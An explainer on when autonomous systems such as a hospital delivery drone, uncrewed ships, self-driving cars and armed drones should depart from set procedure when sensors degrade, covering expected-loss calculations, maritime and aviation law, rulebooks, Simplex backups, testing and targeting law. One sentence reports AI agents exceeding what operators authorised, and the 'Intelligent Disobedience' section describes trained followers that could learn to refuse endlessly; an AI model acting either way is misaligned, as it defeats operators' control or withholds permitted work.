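The drone's judgement is equally good in all three rows. Relying on it helps where smoke is common and does harm where smoke is rare, because a drone that rarely meets smoke makes far more landings in clear air, and it can make a mistake on any of them. The rarer the smoke, the more accurate the drone's judgement must be for discretion to help.

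Rare degradation also makes that accuracy harder to demonstrate. The hospital needs only 8 varied clear landings without a wrong switch to be 95% confident that the rate of wrong switches is below 34%. It needs about 100 for the 3.1% limit and about 1,000 for the 0.3% limit.

The hospital can partly avoid this problem by granting discretion only when smoke is likely. If smoke affects one landing in a thousand overall but one in ten when the fire service has reported a fire nearby, the operator could let the system switch only after such a report. The limit would then be 34% instead of 0.3%.

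None of this favours discretion over a written exception. Suppose the procedure says "if the smoke detector raises an alarm, use the thermal camera", with the same detector and threshold. The drone will then make the same flights and errors, with the same losses, but the hospital can review the exception beforehand. Since anyone can foresee smoke, there is little reason to leave it to the drone's discretion.

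The main dispute is about unforeseen cases. The inequality still holds for them, but nobody can estimate its values, because the designer doesn't know how often such cases occur or how well the drone will recognise them, and can't test a situation no one has thought of.

The harm from a wrong departure may also be much larger. A wrong switch adds only 3.67 to the expected loss because the drone still checks the pad with a working camera. If the drone could also land without checking, doing so in clear air would have an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50, about 48.7 more than with the visual camera. Suppose a situation that justified departing came up on one landing in a thousand, with the same gain of 14.05 and the same 80% recognition. Discretion would then reduce the overall expected loss only if the drone landed unchecked by mistake less than about once in 4,300 ordinary landings.

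A designer who can't foresee the situation can still limit what the system is allowed to do. For example, the hospital could let the drone refuse to land for any reason, but never let it land without a check. A guide dog has roughly the same authority when it refuses to cross a road. If the reserve site is open, a needless refusal results in a loss of 10, however badly the drone has misunderstood its surroundings.

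Refusing to land can also do harm, though. If the drone again recognizes smoke 80% of the time, diverting when it detects smoke is better than always trusting the visual camera only if it wrongly diverts on fewer than about 12% of clear landings when smoke is common (10%), or 1.1% when smoke is rare (1%). These limits are stricter than the ones for switching cameras because an unnecessary diversion is worse on average than an unnecessary switch. The advantage of refusing is that the designer knows the worst result in advance.

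Developers reported in 2026 that some AI agents had gone beyond what their operators authorised, which is another reason to be wary of open-ended discretion.

### How the law lets people depart from rules

The law already gives ship's masters and pilots a limited power to depart from rules. At sea, this power comes from Rule 2(b) of the collision regulations, which requires sailors to consider special circumstances "which may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger" (Irish Statute Book).

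Rule 2(a) adds that nothing in the regulations excuses a ship or its owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or any precaution that good seamanship or special circumstances require. *Safety of autonomous shipping* sums up the combined effect as a duty for sailors to always follow the rules and a duty to deviate from them when necessary to avoid an accident. After an accident, there is a good chance that they have broken one or both of those duties.

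Courts have read the power to depart narrowly. Bozzi finds three conditions in the cases:

- The departure was necessary to avoid an immediate and perfectly clear danger.
- The action was reasonably likely to avoid the collision.
- The ship departed no further than it had to.

A ship that departs from the rules must justify doing so with clear evidence. Bozzi mainly addresses Rule 17, which covers the ship that should hold its course, but the same conditions probably apply to Rule 2(b) because it also requires immediate danger.

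"Discretion" is a slightly misleading word here, because a ship's master who breaks the rules unnecessarily is at fault even if they sincerely believed it was the best course. Courts judge necessity by what a prudent sailor would have thought at the time, not with hindsight, and they make generous allowance for someone who had to decide suddenly in a situation that another ship created. It's doubtful that software deserves the same allowance, because it doesn't panic and its designers had years to think about such situations.

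The American rule for pilots is broader. In an emergency that requires immediate action, 14 CFR 91.3(b) (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) lets a pilot deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Under 91.3(c), the pilot must report the deviation in writing if the regulator asks.

According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who uses this authority to deviate from an air traffic control clearance must also notify controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance. Controllers can then move other aircraft out of the way, which restores some of the predictability that the deviation removed. The written report comes too late for that, but the regulator can use it to check whether the pilot was right and whether the rule needs an exception.

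The hospital could apply these conditions to its drone, letting it depart from standard procedure only in immediate danger, only as far as necessary, and only if it warns people nearby and records its reasons. The drone couldn't depart from procedure because of smoke over the pad if it had two minutes of hovering left and the reserve site was open. It probably could if smoke covered both sites and its battery was nearly empty.

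### Systems with no master or pilot aboard

For drones, American law partly answers whether either clause can apply when nobody is on board. 14 CFR 107.21, reproduced in eCFR's *In-flight emergency*, gives the remote pilot of a small drone almost the same power as 91.3(b) does, with the same duty to report on request. The rule still requires a pilot, though not one in the aircraft. If the link fails, the pilot can't use this authority, and the rule doesn't transfer it to the drone.

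The remote pilot could program a departure before take-off, but that would be more like writing an exception than responding to an emergency. The American clauses also excuse departures only from the regulator's rules, not from an operator's own procedure, such as the hospital's instruction to use the visual camera.

Rule 2(b) is easier to apply to an uncrewed ship because it doesn't specify who makes the departure. It requires whoever interprets and complies with the rules to take special circumstances into account, which software could do in principle but would be difficult in practice. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping*, points to the inherent challenge of automating deviations from rules without a human element. "Special circumstances" lacks the precise definition that makes "hold course and speed" fairly easy to code.

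Movaghar (2023) argues in a thesis that the regulations should stay qualitative, with some crucial amendments for autonomous ships. The alternative is to rewrite them with numbers that a computer can apply. Movaghar's position seems right for Rule 2(b), at least, because sailors would still need a general clause for whatever a precise list of special circumstances left out.

In May 2026, the UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), which IMO (2026) calls the first global code for autonomous ships. The code covers cargo ships and isn't mandatory. Under the code, a ship should always have a human master, who may work from a remote operations centre ashore unless there are people on board, in which case the master should be on board too. Several masters can share a voyage, but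 only one should be responsible at any time.

Under the code, companies should preserve the master's "overriding authority", and the master should have the means to intervene. The controls for overriding the navigation software should be simple, work independently of that software, and take effect immediately. The software shouldn't use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. It should stay within preset limits as it follows the route, and alert the master if circumstances call for deviating from the plan.

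If a ship leaves the conditions it can operate in safely, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and risk-assessed in advance. If that isn't enough, contingency plans apply, and a person is in charge of whatever they don't cover. This is the middle position. The code's chapters on human oversight, fallback and navigation don't give the software the power to depart from standard procedures on its own.

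The software may still need some discretion to depart from the rules. The code requires autonomous ships to comply with the collision regulations, including Rule 2(b), which allows for departures necessary to avoid immediate danger. If a ship loses its link to its remote operators while another vessel is closing on it, the software has to decide whether the danger is immediate, because no one else can.

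A fallback may not solve the problem either. Suppose the ship must hold its course and speed for a crossing vessel, but its planned response to losing the link is to stop. Stopping could break the rule that the other vessel is relying on. The designers can write an exception, such as holding course until the crossing vessel has passed, but the exception could be dangerous if that vessel fails to keep clear.

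Even with a working link, a master ashore may be unable to make good use of the authority to depart from standard procedure. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz uses the term "capability gap" for cases where the master is responsible but lacks the information, time or means to intervene. For example, two ships three nautical miles apart, heading towards each other at 15 knots each, will meet in six minutes. If the master spends four of those minutes working out what the sensors can still detect, only two remain to decide and turn the ship.

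Leite Neves da Luz wants the IMO's planned trial period to test such cases, including degraded links and attempts to override the software under time pressure, instead of just counting voyages without accidents. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. If the trials show that remote masters often can't intervene in time, the IMO will have to decide whether to restrict where these ships sail or give their software a carefully limited power to depart from standard procedures.

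## Building departures into a system and testing them

Suppose the hospital decides that its drone may sometimes land without confirmation from the visual camera. Engineers then have to turn that decision into software, and show that the drone departs from its procedure when it should and otherwise follows it. They can list exceptions, rank the rules, write a logic in which exceptions override rules, add a simple controller that can take over, or train the system to decide when to depart. All of these methods work much better when the sensors are right, so the main thing to compare is what each still guarantees when the sensors are wrong.

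### What the perception software has to report

Perception software should be able to report "unknown" or a degraded status, so that the system does not mistake a blurred picture for an empty pad. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They want engineers to write a contract for each component, stating the conditions the component assumes and what its output should satisfy under those conditions.

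A contract for the drone's person detector might state that it misses at most 2% of people if the painted H is visible at normal contrast and the image is less than 0.2 seconds old. If the H isn't visible, the detector has to output "unknown". But a contract's writers can only list the assumptions they know they are making.

### Listed exceptions

The simplest method is a table of conditions and responses. The drone's might look like this:

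| Visual camera | Thermal camera | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Any state | Check the pad with the visual camera |
| Degraded by smoke | Working | Check the pad with the thermal camera |
| Degraded by smoke | Degraded or unknown | Fly to the reserve site |
| Degraded by fog, or unknown | Any state | Fly to the reserve site |

If the software works as written, the drone will choose only responses the hospital has approved, whatever the sensors report. Wrong inputs can still lead it to choose the wrong one. If it mistakes fog for smoke, it will use the thermal camera where that camera may fail, but it won't choose an unapproved response such as landing in the car park.

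Engineers can also check the whole table by computer. If ten conditions can each be present, absent or unknown, a program can quickly search all 59,049 combinations for any with no response or conflicting responses.

### Ranked rules

A rulebook ranks rules by importance so that a planner can work out which one to break when it can't satisfy them all. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule gives an outcome a score for how badly it violates that rule. For example, a speed-limit rule could count the seconds spent above the limit. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

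In one example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop crosses a double line because avoiding a collision ranks higher than staying in the lane. No outcome is completely ruled out, because every available outcome may be bad, and the car must still choose the least bad one. If the operator adopts the ranking as part of the procedure, crossing the line follows a very general written exception rather than departing from the procedure.

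Suppose the hospital ranks three rules for the drone, starting with the most important:

1. Keep the chance of landing on a person below 1%.
2. Confirm with the visual camera that the pad is empty.
3. Deliver to this pad.

With the earlier numbers, a clear picture in smoke leaves a 2.2% chance that someone is on the pad if it comes from the visual camera, and 0.6% if it comes from the thermal camera. Before checking the pad, the drone can score its options:

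| Option | Risk above 1% | Skips visual confirmation | Fails to deliver here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land if the visual camera shows a clear pad | 1.2 points | 0 | 0 |
| Land if the thermal camera shows a clear pad | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fly to the reserve site | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The drone flies to the reserve site, which breaks only the lowest-ranked rule. If the reserve site is closed, the drone relies on the thermal camera. But if the hospital ranked delivery above visual confirmation, the drone would rely on the thermal camera even with the reserve site open. The ranking largely determines what the drone does, so the hospital has to agree on it in advance.

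The 1% threshold is an addition to Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, which compare known outcomes, whereas a planner has only probabilities. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold below which the rule counts as satisfied. Without a threshold, even a tiny difference in the risk of breaking the top rule would outweigh every rule below it, and the drone might never deliver to a pad.

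An instruction to put safety first leaves a lot undecided, because the best action can depend on how risk is measured. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If it keeps its speed, there is a 0.1% chance that one will step out and be hit. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1%, because some pedestrians will think it is giving way, though the impact would be less violent. A rule that tolerates a 0.1% chance of collision favours keeping speed. A stricter rule favours braking hard or moving a metre sideways, depending on how much the car may leave its lane. A rule based on the worst possible impact can favour slowing gently.

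Controllers can apply rulebooks fast enough for driving, but somewhat less strictly. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that sorts nine families of rules into four tiers and makes a new plan ten times a second. It logs how far each plan breaks each rule, which would be very useful to an investigator. In 150 scenarios from Waymo's public driving data, the controller followed safety and traffic rules about as well on average as a replay of the human driver's path, although its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 percentage points lower.

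To save time, the controller adds up weighted penalties instead of enforcing the ranking exactly. Suppose a safety rule has a weight of 1,000 and a comfort rule a weight of 1, and each penalty is the weight times the square of the violation. Breaking the safety rule by 0.1 then adds a penalty of 10, while breaking the comfort rule by 4 adds 16, so the controller breaks the safety rule. Real weights can make such choices rare, but the controller enforces even collision avoidance only through a large penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore don't claim that the controller is formally safe.

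Even with a strict ranking, the planner checks its rules only against the software's model of the world. If the thermal camera's true miss rate in smoke is 30% instead of 10%, the chance that someone is on the pad after a clear picture is 1.8%, not 0.6%. The planner still scores the top rule as satisfied, and the log shows no violation.

### Logic in which exceptions defeat rules

In defeasible logic, a general rule holds until contrary evidence or a stronger rule defeats it. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes work that uses a version of this logic for traffic rules, with added symbols for what a driver must, may and must not do. The drone's rules could be:

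- **Rule A:** before landing, the drone must check the pad with the visual camera.
- **Rule B:** if there is smoke, it may check with the thermal camera instead.
- **Priority:** Rule B defeats Rule A.
- **Defeater:** if there is fog, Rule B doesn't apply.

A defeater blocks a conclusion without proving the opposite. Here it removes the permission to use the thermal camera, so Rule A applies again. Since the visual camera can't confirm anything in fog, the drone can't land.

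A set of rules with exceptions is shorter than a table that covers every combination, and the hospital can add an exception without rewriting the other rules. It can also keep the rules in a separate module from the software that makes decisions. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) proposes this design for any vehicle that needs to know which rules apply.

Defeasible logic prevents the software from reaching contradictory conclusions. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, the software reaches neither conclusion, so the designer needs a default response such as flying to the reserve site. But the logic can't correct a faulty input. If the fog detector fails and reports nothing, the defeater doesn't apply, and Rule B permits the thermal camera in fog. The designer can avoid this by making Rule B require positive evidence that there is no fog.

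### A simple controller that can take over

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a complex controller that they can't fully verify. When a monitor detects imminent danger, decision logic switches control to a simple backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

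In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) apply this architecture to perception. A neural network detects objects for ordinary driving, while a simple geometric algorithm uses lidar to look for obstacles that the network missed. The algorithm doesn't identify the obstacles, because the car can avoid them without knowing what they are. Skipping identification avoids one cause of a fatal crash in their survey, in which the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. It also makes the algorithm simple enough to analyse mathematically, so they could calculate how large an obstacle must be to guarantee its detection at a given distance.

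The design closest to the hospital drone is for an air taxi that lands vertically. In *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a lidar on the underside checks the landing path. If it detects an obstacle that the main software has missed, the backup makes the aircraft stop and hover. Like the car in fog, the aircraft must be able to stop within the distance at which it is certain to detect an obstacle, which limits its speed. With the paper's worst-case deceleration of 1.34 metres per second squared and a computing time of 0.2 seconds, the aircraft can descend at 7.1 metres per second when the lidar is reliable to 20 metres, but only 4.9 when bad weather reduces this to 10. The aircraft therefore needs a current estimate of its lidar's reliable range.

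Bansal and colleagues saw no collisions in their simulations. They didn't include the main software, and treated every obstacle the lidar detected as one the main software had missed. The simulations therefore tested how the backup responded to missed obstacles, but not how often it would interrupt a normal landing.

The guarantee holds only if obstacles are too large to fit between the laser beams, the data are fresh, and a missing echo within the lidar's reliable range means that nothing is there. The last condition fails if smoke absorbs the pulse and the system hasn't reduced its estimate of the range. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that a Simplex system is certain to remain safe only if the backup and the decision module run correctly.

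A simple backup is good at preventing a dangerous landing, but it can't work out when an unusual landing would be justified. It therefore suits a drone whose only discretion is to refuse to land.

### Learned judgement

Engineers could instead train a neural network on thousands of simulated landings, rewarding deliveries and penalising injuries, until it learns when to depart from the procedure. The network might respond well to combinations of problems that nobody thought to list. But tests measure only its average performance in conditions like those tested. They can't guarantee that any particular decision will be right, and degraded sensors often produce unfamiliar inputs.

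Engineers can limit the damage from a neural network's mistakes by checking each of its commands before the system carries it out. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that such checks can keep a system safe even if nobody has verified the backup controller in advance. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks still need accurate positions, because if a sensor gives the wrong position for another aircraft, a check could approve a command that leads to a collision.

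For the hospital drone, the best choice is probably a table of exceptions for smoke and fog, with a simple backup that prevents any unchecked landing. A learned system could then choose among the remaining options, and its mistakes would usually lead to a lost delivery rather than an injury.

### Refusals, reasons and overrides

A system that can act against its instructions needs a way for people to question and correct it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. It is a position paper with no experiments, and it covers machines that refuse a user's command but not departures from a standing procedure.

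Slavkovik and colleagues have the machine check first whether a command is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and finally whether it is efficient. Checking every command this way would be slow, so they suggest letting certain conditions trigger the checks, such as a low battery or a command that interrupts another task. Alternatively, the designer could list the commands to refuse, or the machine could learn from a sample of commands which ones need checking.

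Whether the user may override a refusal depends on the reason for it:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

The main idea is that users may accept a risk to themselves but not on behalf of people nearby. The paper isn't entirely consistent, though. Its table allows an override when only the user is in danger, but the text says that when a robot guide dog refuses to lead its owner in front of a car, the owner should have no choice.

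A user can insist on something illegal only if they have the authority to override, understand which norm the machine will break, and accept liability. The safety check comes before the legal check, so a command that endangers other people should fail before its legality is considered.

Every refusal has to come with reasons the user can dispute. If the task proved impossible, the machine should give a record of what it tried and what happened. If it refused on safety grounds, it should give a safety analysis. The reasons should also show why the machine couldn't have decided otherwise.

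Much of this applies to standing procedures too. Before departing from a procedure, the drone could check whether it can still follow it, whether doing so is safe, which rules each alternative would break, and, last, how fast each option is. Its reasons for departing might be that the visual camera can't find the H, the thermal camera shows no one, the reserve site is closed, and the battery will last 40 seconds. It should save the images along with its reasons, since those reasons may rest on a false reading.

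The override table is harder to apply when the sensors are degraded. Suppose the drone refuses to land because its thermal camera has mistaken a warm drain cover for a person. A nurse beside the pad can see that it is empty. The table doesn't let the operator override the refusal, because the drone's reason is danger to someone else. Yet the operator is only correcting a factual mistake, not asking the drone to risk anyone's life.

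The hospital should therefore let an authorised person correct the drone's information about the pad, even if nobody may order it to land on someone. A mistaken correction could be dangerous, so the person should have to confirm that they, or someone they are in contact with, can see the whole pad. Calling off a departure from procedure should be easier. An operator should be able to order the drone to hold or fly to the reserve site without first justifying the order, as long as the drone has enough battery to do so.

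### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

A mathematical model can help show when refusing is the best choice. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a leader and a follower, such as a blind person and a guide dog. The leader proposes an action, which happens if the follower obeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

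The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal, but can't tell a harmful action from one that is merely unhelpful. The follower can distinguish all three. The leader receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being harmed and 0 otherwise. In the version of the game meant for training software, the follower receives:

| Follower's choice | Action is harmful | Action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
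| Disobey | +1 | −1 |
| Obey | −1 | 0 |

The follower's best strategy is to block harmful actions and obey the rest. Hornig and Mirsky show that the leader reaches the goal if a safe route exists and both players choose well. The follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, so a designer could build one that deals only with safety.

#### Safety traps

A safety trap is a set of situations from which the leader can never reach the goal, because no action there leads to it and every harmless action leads back into the set. The follower can avoid harm forever by blocking each harmful action the leader proposes, and it earns a point each time it does. A system trained with these rewards might learn to seek out safety traps, so a designer should avoid rewarding it repeatedly for refusing the same action.

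The air taxi can end up in a practical version of this trap. If the main software keeps missing an obstacle in the landing path, the backup keeps the aircraft hovering until a person helps. Hovering can't keep a real aircraft safe forever, because it will run out of power. The hospital drone's two-minute limit on hovering gets it out of the trap, as long as the reserve site is open.

#### When the follower is unsure

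The follower in this game always knows which actions are harmful, but degraded sensing removes that knowledge. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes and that a follower might obey a harmful command. The game's rewards make it possible to calculate what an unsure follower should do in a single step.

Let p be the probability that the proposed action is harmful. If the follower disobeys, it receives 1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 2p − 1. If it obeys, it receives −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an average of −p. Disobeying is better when:

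2p − 1 > −p, or p > 1/3

The follower should therefore obey a command that has a 30% chance of causing harm. That risk is unacceptable for a landing drone, whose own losses give a threshold of only about 1%, as before. The game's threshold is higher because, in the game, a needless refusal is as bad as obeying a harmful command. The paper's initial description of the game doesn't mention a penalty for obeying a harmful command, and without one the threshold would be 1/2.

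A low threshold protects people on the pad but makes the drone more likely to get stuck. If the drone has only its visual camera, a picture showing an empty pad through smoke doesn't bring the risk below 1%. If further pictures add no information, the drone will keep refusing to land even if the pad is empty, because it can't recognise the safe route to its goal. This can't happen in the original game, because the follower always recognises a safe action.

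### Scoring four outcomes

To test a system that can depart from its procedure, engineers have to count its mistakes when it departs and when it complies. Suppose they run 1,000 trials, 900 in which the drone should follow the procedure and 100 in which it should depart. The results might be:

| System's choice | Procedure was right (900) | Departure was right (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Departed | 9 unjustified departures | 80 justified departures |
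| Complied | 891 justified compliances | 20 unjustified compliances |

The system chose correctly in 97.1% of trials, but a drone that never departed would score 90% despite failing every time a departure was needed. Engineers should therefore report the rates of unjustified departure (here 1%) and unjustified compliance (here 20%) separately. They should also adjust for how often each situation arises in service. If only one landing in a thousand calls for a departure, a drone with these error rates will make about twelve unjustified departures for every justified one.

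Before running the trials, engineers also have to define a justified decision in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome. If the drone follows procedure and lands on a grey blur, its compliance is unjustified even if the pad happens to be empty. A reasonable test for a departure is whether its expected loss was lower than that of every permitted response, given the evidence the drone could have had at the time. Testers can estimate this because they control the smoke, know the true state of each sensor, and can place dummies on the pad.

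### Injected faults and simulation

Real degradation is rare and dangerous, so engineers usually test with faults they introduce on purpose. For the hospital drone, they could add smoke to the camera images, freeze a picture, delay the data, make the altitude reading drift, or cut the radio link. They should also degrade both cameras together, as ice might, because testing one fault at a time would miss common-cause failures.

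Where engineers insert a fault determines what the test can measure. Bansal and colleagues tested their car's response to missed obstacles by creating the misses artificially, and did not study what causes such misses. This is a good way to test the backup, but it doesn't show how often smoke would cause a miss. To measure that, engineers have to degrade the raw images and run the whole system.

Simulation can also help find the point at which a system should stop relying on its own judgement. In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, Costello and Xu simulated a threat aircraft approaching an uncrewed surveillance aircraft. The surveillance aircraft had to withdraw temporarily when the threat was 20 nautical miles away, and leave for good at 10. Costello and Xu tested three sizes of error in each sensor's measurements of direction,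 elevation angle and distance, and ran all 729 combinations for the radar and infrared sensors.

Costello and Xu used the opinions of four senior naval officers to judge that the aircraft could make these decisions soundly if its estimate of the threat's position was wrong by less than 800 metres at the longer distance and 400 metres at the shorter one. They then fitted equations that predict this error from the quality of the sensors. A designer could use such an equation to set when the aircraft stops deciding for itself.

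In 25 further runs, the equations' predictions were off by about 6% on average at 20 miles and 9% at 10 miles. Some were off by as much as 30%, but every prediction that was off by more than 10% overstated the error, which is safer than understating it.

There is reason to be cautious about the equations, because both imply that the aircraft locates the threat more accurately when its radar measures distance less accurately, which is unlikely to be true in general. This result may have arisen because the simulator reused the same random draws in all 729 runs, changing only the size of the errors. Costello and Xu suggest repeating the runs with new random draws.

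Flight trials can reveal problems that a simulation leaves out. Costello and Xu describe tests of an autonomous supply helicopter with a safety pilot on board. The pilot had to take over at least twice because the helicopter's model of its surroundings was wrong, once to avoid flying into trees. The team then made the helicopter wait before moving so that its computers had more time to process the sensor data, and saw no further problems with its choice of path.

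### Recording choices without executing them

Engineers can also run the decision software in what is often called shadow mode, on real flights but without control of the aircraft. The drone follows its existing procedure under a pilot's supervision, while the software records whether it would have departed from it and why. An observer at the pad records whether anyone else was there. This tests the software with real sensors without the risk that the drone will carry out an unjustified departure.

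But the trial can't show what would have happened next, such as what the sensors would have detected if the software had moved the aircraft sideways for a better view. And once the real flight differs from the one the software would have flown, the software is responding to a situation it wouldn't have been in. Shadow trials are therefore best for testing the first decision to depart, and engineers need simulation or supervised flights to test the rest of the manoeuvre.

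### How many trials are enough

Suppose the drone makes no unjustified departures in n independent trials. If its true rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of this result would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 3,000. Zero unjustified departures in 3,000 trials therefore supports a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n trials with no unjustified departures is about 3/n. If one occurs, the same conclusion requires about 4,700 trials in total.

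Stricter limits require more trials. The hospital would need about 13,000 trials without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a drone meets the limit calculated earlier, which is less than one mistaken unchecked landing in 4,300 ordinary landings.

The result applies only to the conditions in the trials. If the 3,000 trials cover ten kinds of weather equally, each kind has only 300, which supports a rate below 1 in 100 for that kind. Shadow trials on ordinary flights would mostly be in clear air. If smoke affects one landing in a thousand, the hospital would need about 3 million flights to collect 3,000 smoky landings, so most of its evidence about smoke will have to come from staged trials and simulation.

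A drone that never departs will also pass this test, so engineers need a separate set of trials in which departing is right. If the drone departs correctly in all 59 of 59 trials, the engineers can be 95% confident that it does so at least 95% of the time in those conditions.

If the drone fails a trial, engineers will normally change the software and test it again. They shouldn't count the old version's successes toward the new version's results, because the change may have introduced other mistakes. They should also set aside some scenarios that they never use for development. Otherwise they may only show that the drone can handle the 3,000 trials they tuned it to pass.

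## Military systems that must identify targets with degraded sensors or links

Suppose an armed drone watches a road in front of an army unit. Its procedure allows it to attack enemy fighters approaching the unit once its visual camera has identified them. Smoke drifts across the road, and the drone detects four people walking towards the unit. Unlike the hospital drone, which only had to find out whether anyone was on the pad, the armed drone also has to find out who these people are, and it will try to kill them if it classifies them as enemies.

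Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, name three things that set military robots apart from civilian ones: the intent to harm, a thinking adversary, and the pressure to decide faster than the other side. These make the usual fallbacks less attractive. A robotaxi that can't tell what is ahead can usually stop. An armed drone that can't identify four people can hold its fire, but if they are attackers, soldiers may die while it waits. If it fires, it may kill farmers or a patrol from its own army.

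### Sensors that an enemy degrades on purpose

American policy on autonomous weapons lists enemy interference, including jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals), as a cause of failure alongside software errors and degraded communications (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Jamming is often easy to notice because a signal disappears. Spoofing and decoys are worse because they can leave the sensor with a clear picture of something that isn't there.

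In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher Kate Devitt describes a ground robot whose software is 95% confident that there is an enemy truck ahead. In normal light, with obstacles like those in the training data, a commander could reasonably believe it. In fog, the software might mistake every vehicle for a truck. An enemy could also produce the same 95% with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, so it is a poor guide to what is really there when someone is deliberately creating images that fit.

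Test results are also less useful against an enemy. Suppose a detector wrongly identifies 1% of civilians as fighters in nine kinds of conditions and 11% in a tenth kind. If all ten are equally common, the average is 2%. But an enemy who knows about the worst conditions may be able to produce them at will, and the error rate would then be 11%. Wald's rule of judging each option by its worst case seemed too cautious for the hospital drone, but it makes more sense when an opponent can choose the conditions.

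An adversary can also exploit written exceptions and fallbacks. If the armed drone always flies home when it loses its radio link, a cheap jammer can remove it from the battle. If it always switches to its thermal camera in smoke, the enemy can light a fire and set out heated dummies. Combining different sensors helps, and Devitt recommends it, but she also warns that a creative adversary could plant false information across several types of data at once, which would be a deliberate common-cause failure.

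### Rules of engagement and positive identification

**Rules of engagement** are orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force. They can be stricter than the law but never more permissive. They often require **positive identification** before an attack. The card that American land forces carried in Iraq in 2003 defined this as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". The card required a soldier without that certainty to contact the next higher commander for a decision.

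A sensor that restores detection doesn't necessarily restore identification. Radar may show a vehicle through fog, and a thermal camera may show a warm body through smoke, but neither can establish by itself that someone is a fighter. That depends on details such as a uniform or a weapon, on what the person is doing, and often on intelligence from elsewhere. Smoke can hide those details even when the thermal camera shows the shapes of people clearly.

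### What the law requires when there is doubt

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. Three of its articles limit any departure by a weapon:

- **Distinction (Article 48).** Forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against the military ones.
- **Precautions in attack (Article 57).** People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
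- **Doubt (Article 50).** If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, forces must consider that person a civilian.

An army writes its own procedures and rules of engagement, so it can rewrite them or authorise a weapon to depart from them, but it can't do either with these articles.

#### Why the value of the mission isn't enough

A designer who applied the hospital drone's expected-loss method to the armed drone would get into trouble quickly. Let p be the probability that a person is a fighter, V the value of stopping a fighter, and C the cost of killing a civilian. Firing has a better expected result than holding fire when:

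p × V > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + V)

If V and C are equal, the drone should fire when p is above 50%. If the designer values protecting this unit so highly that V is nine times C, the threshold falls to 10%, and the drone would fire at people who were nine times as likely to be civilians as fighters. With a large enough V, the drone would fire at almost anyone under this formula.

Under the law, an attacker weighs the expected military advantage against the harm to nearby civilians only after identifying a military target. That advantage doesn't turn an unidentified person into a military target. A designer should therefore treat identification as a separate condition that no amount of mission value can offset, much like the highest-priority rule in a rulebook.

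States disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it stated that Article 50 applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect their troops. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but in 2023 it revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume people are protected unless the available information indicates they are military objectives. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), argue that the certainty a reasonable commander needs depends partly on what is at stake.

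On that last view, mission value somewhat affects the standard. It still wouldn't justify a more permissive rule for smoke, because smoke reduces what the drone can detect without changing what is at stake. The added doubt is a reason to hold fire.

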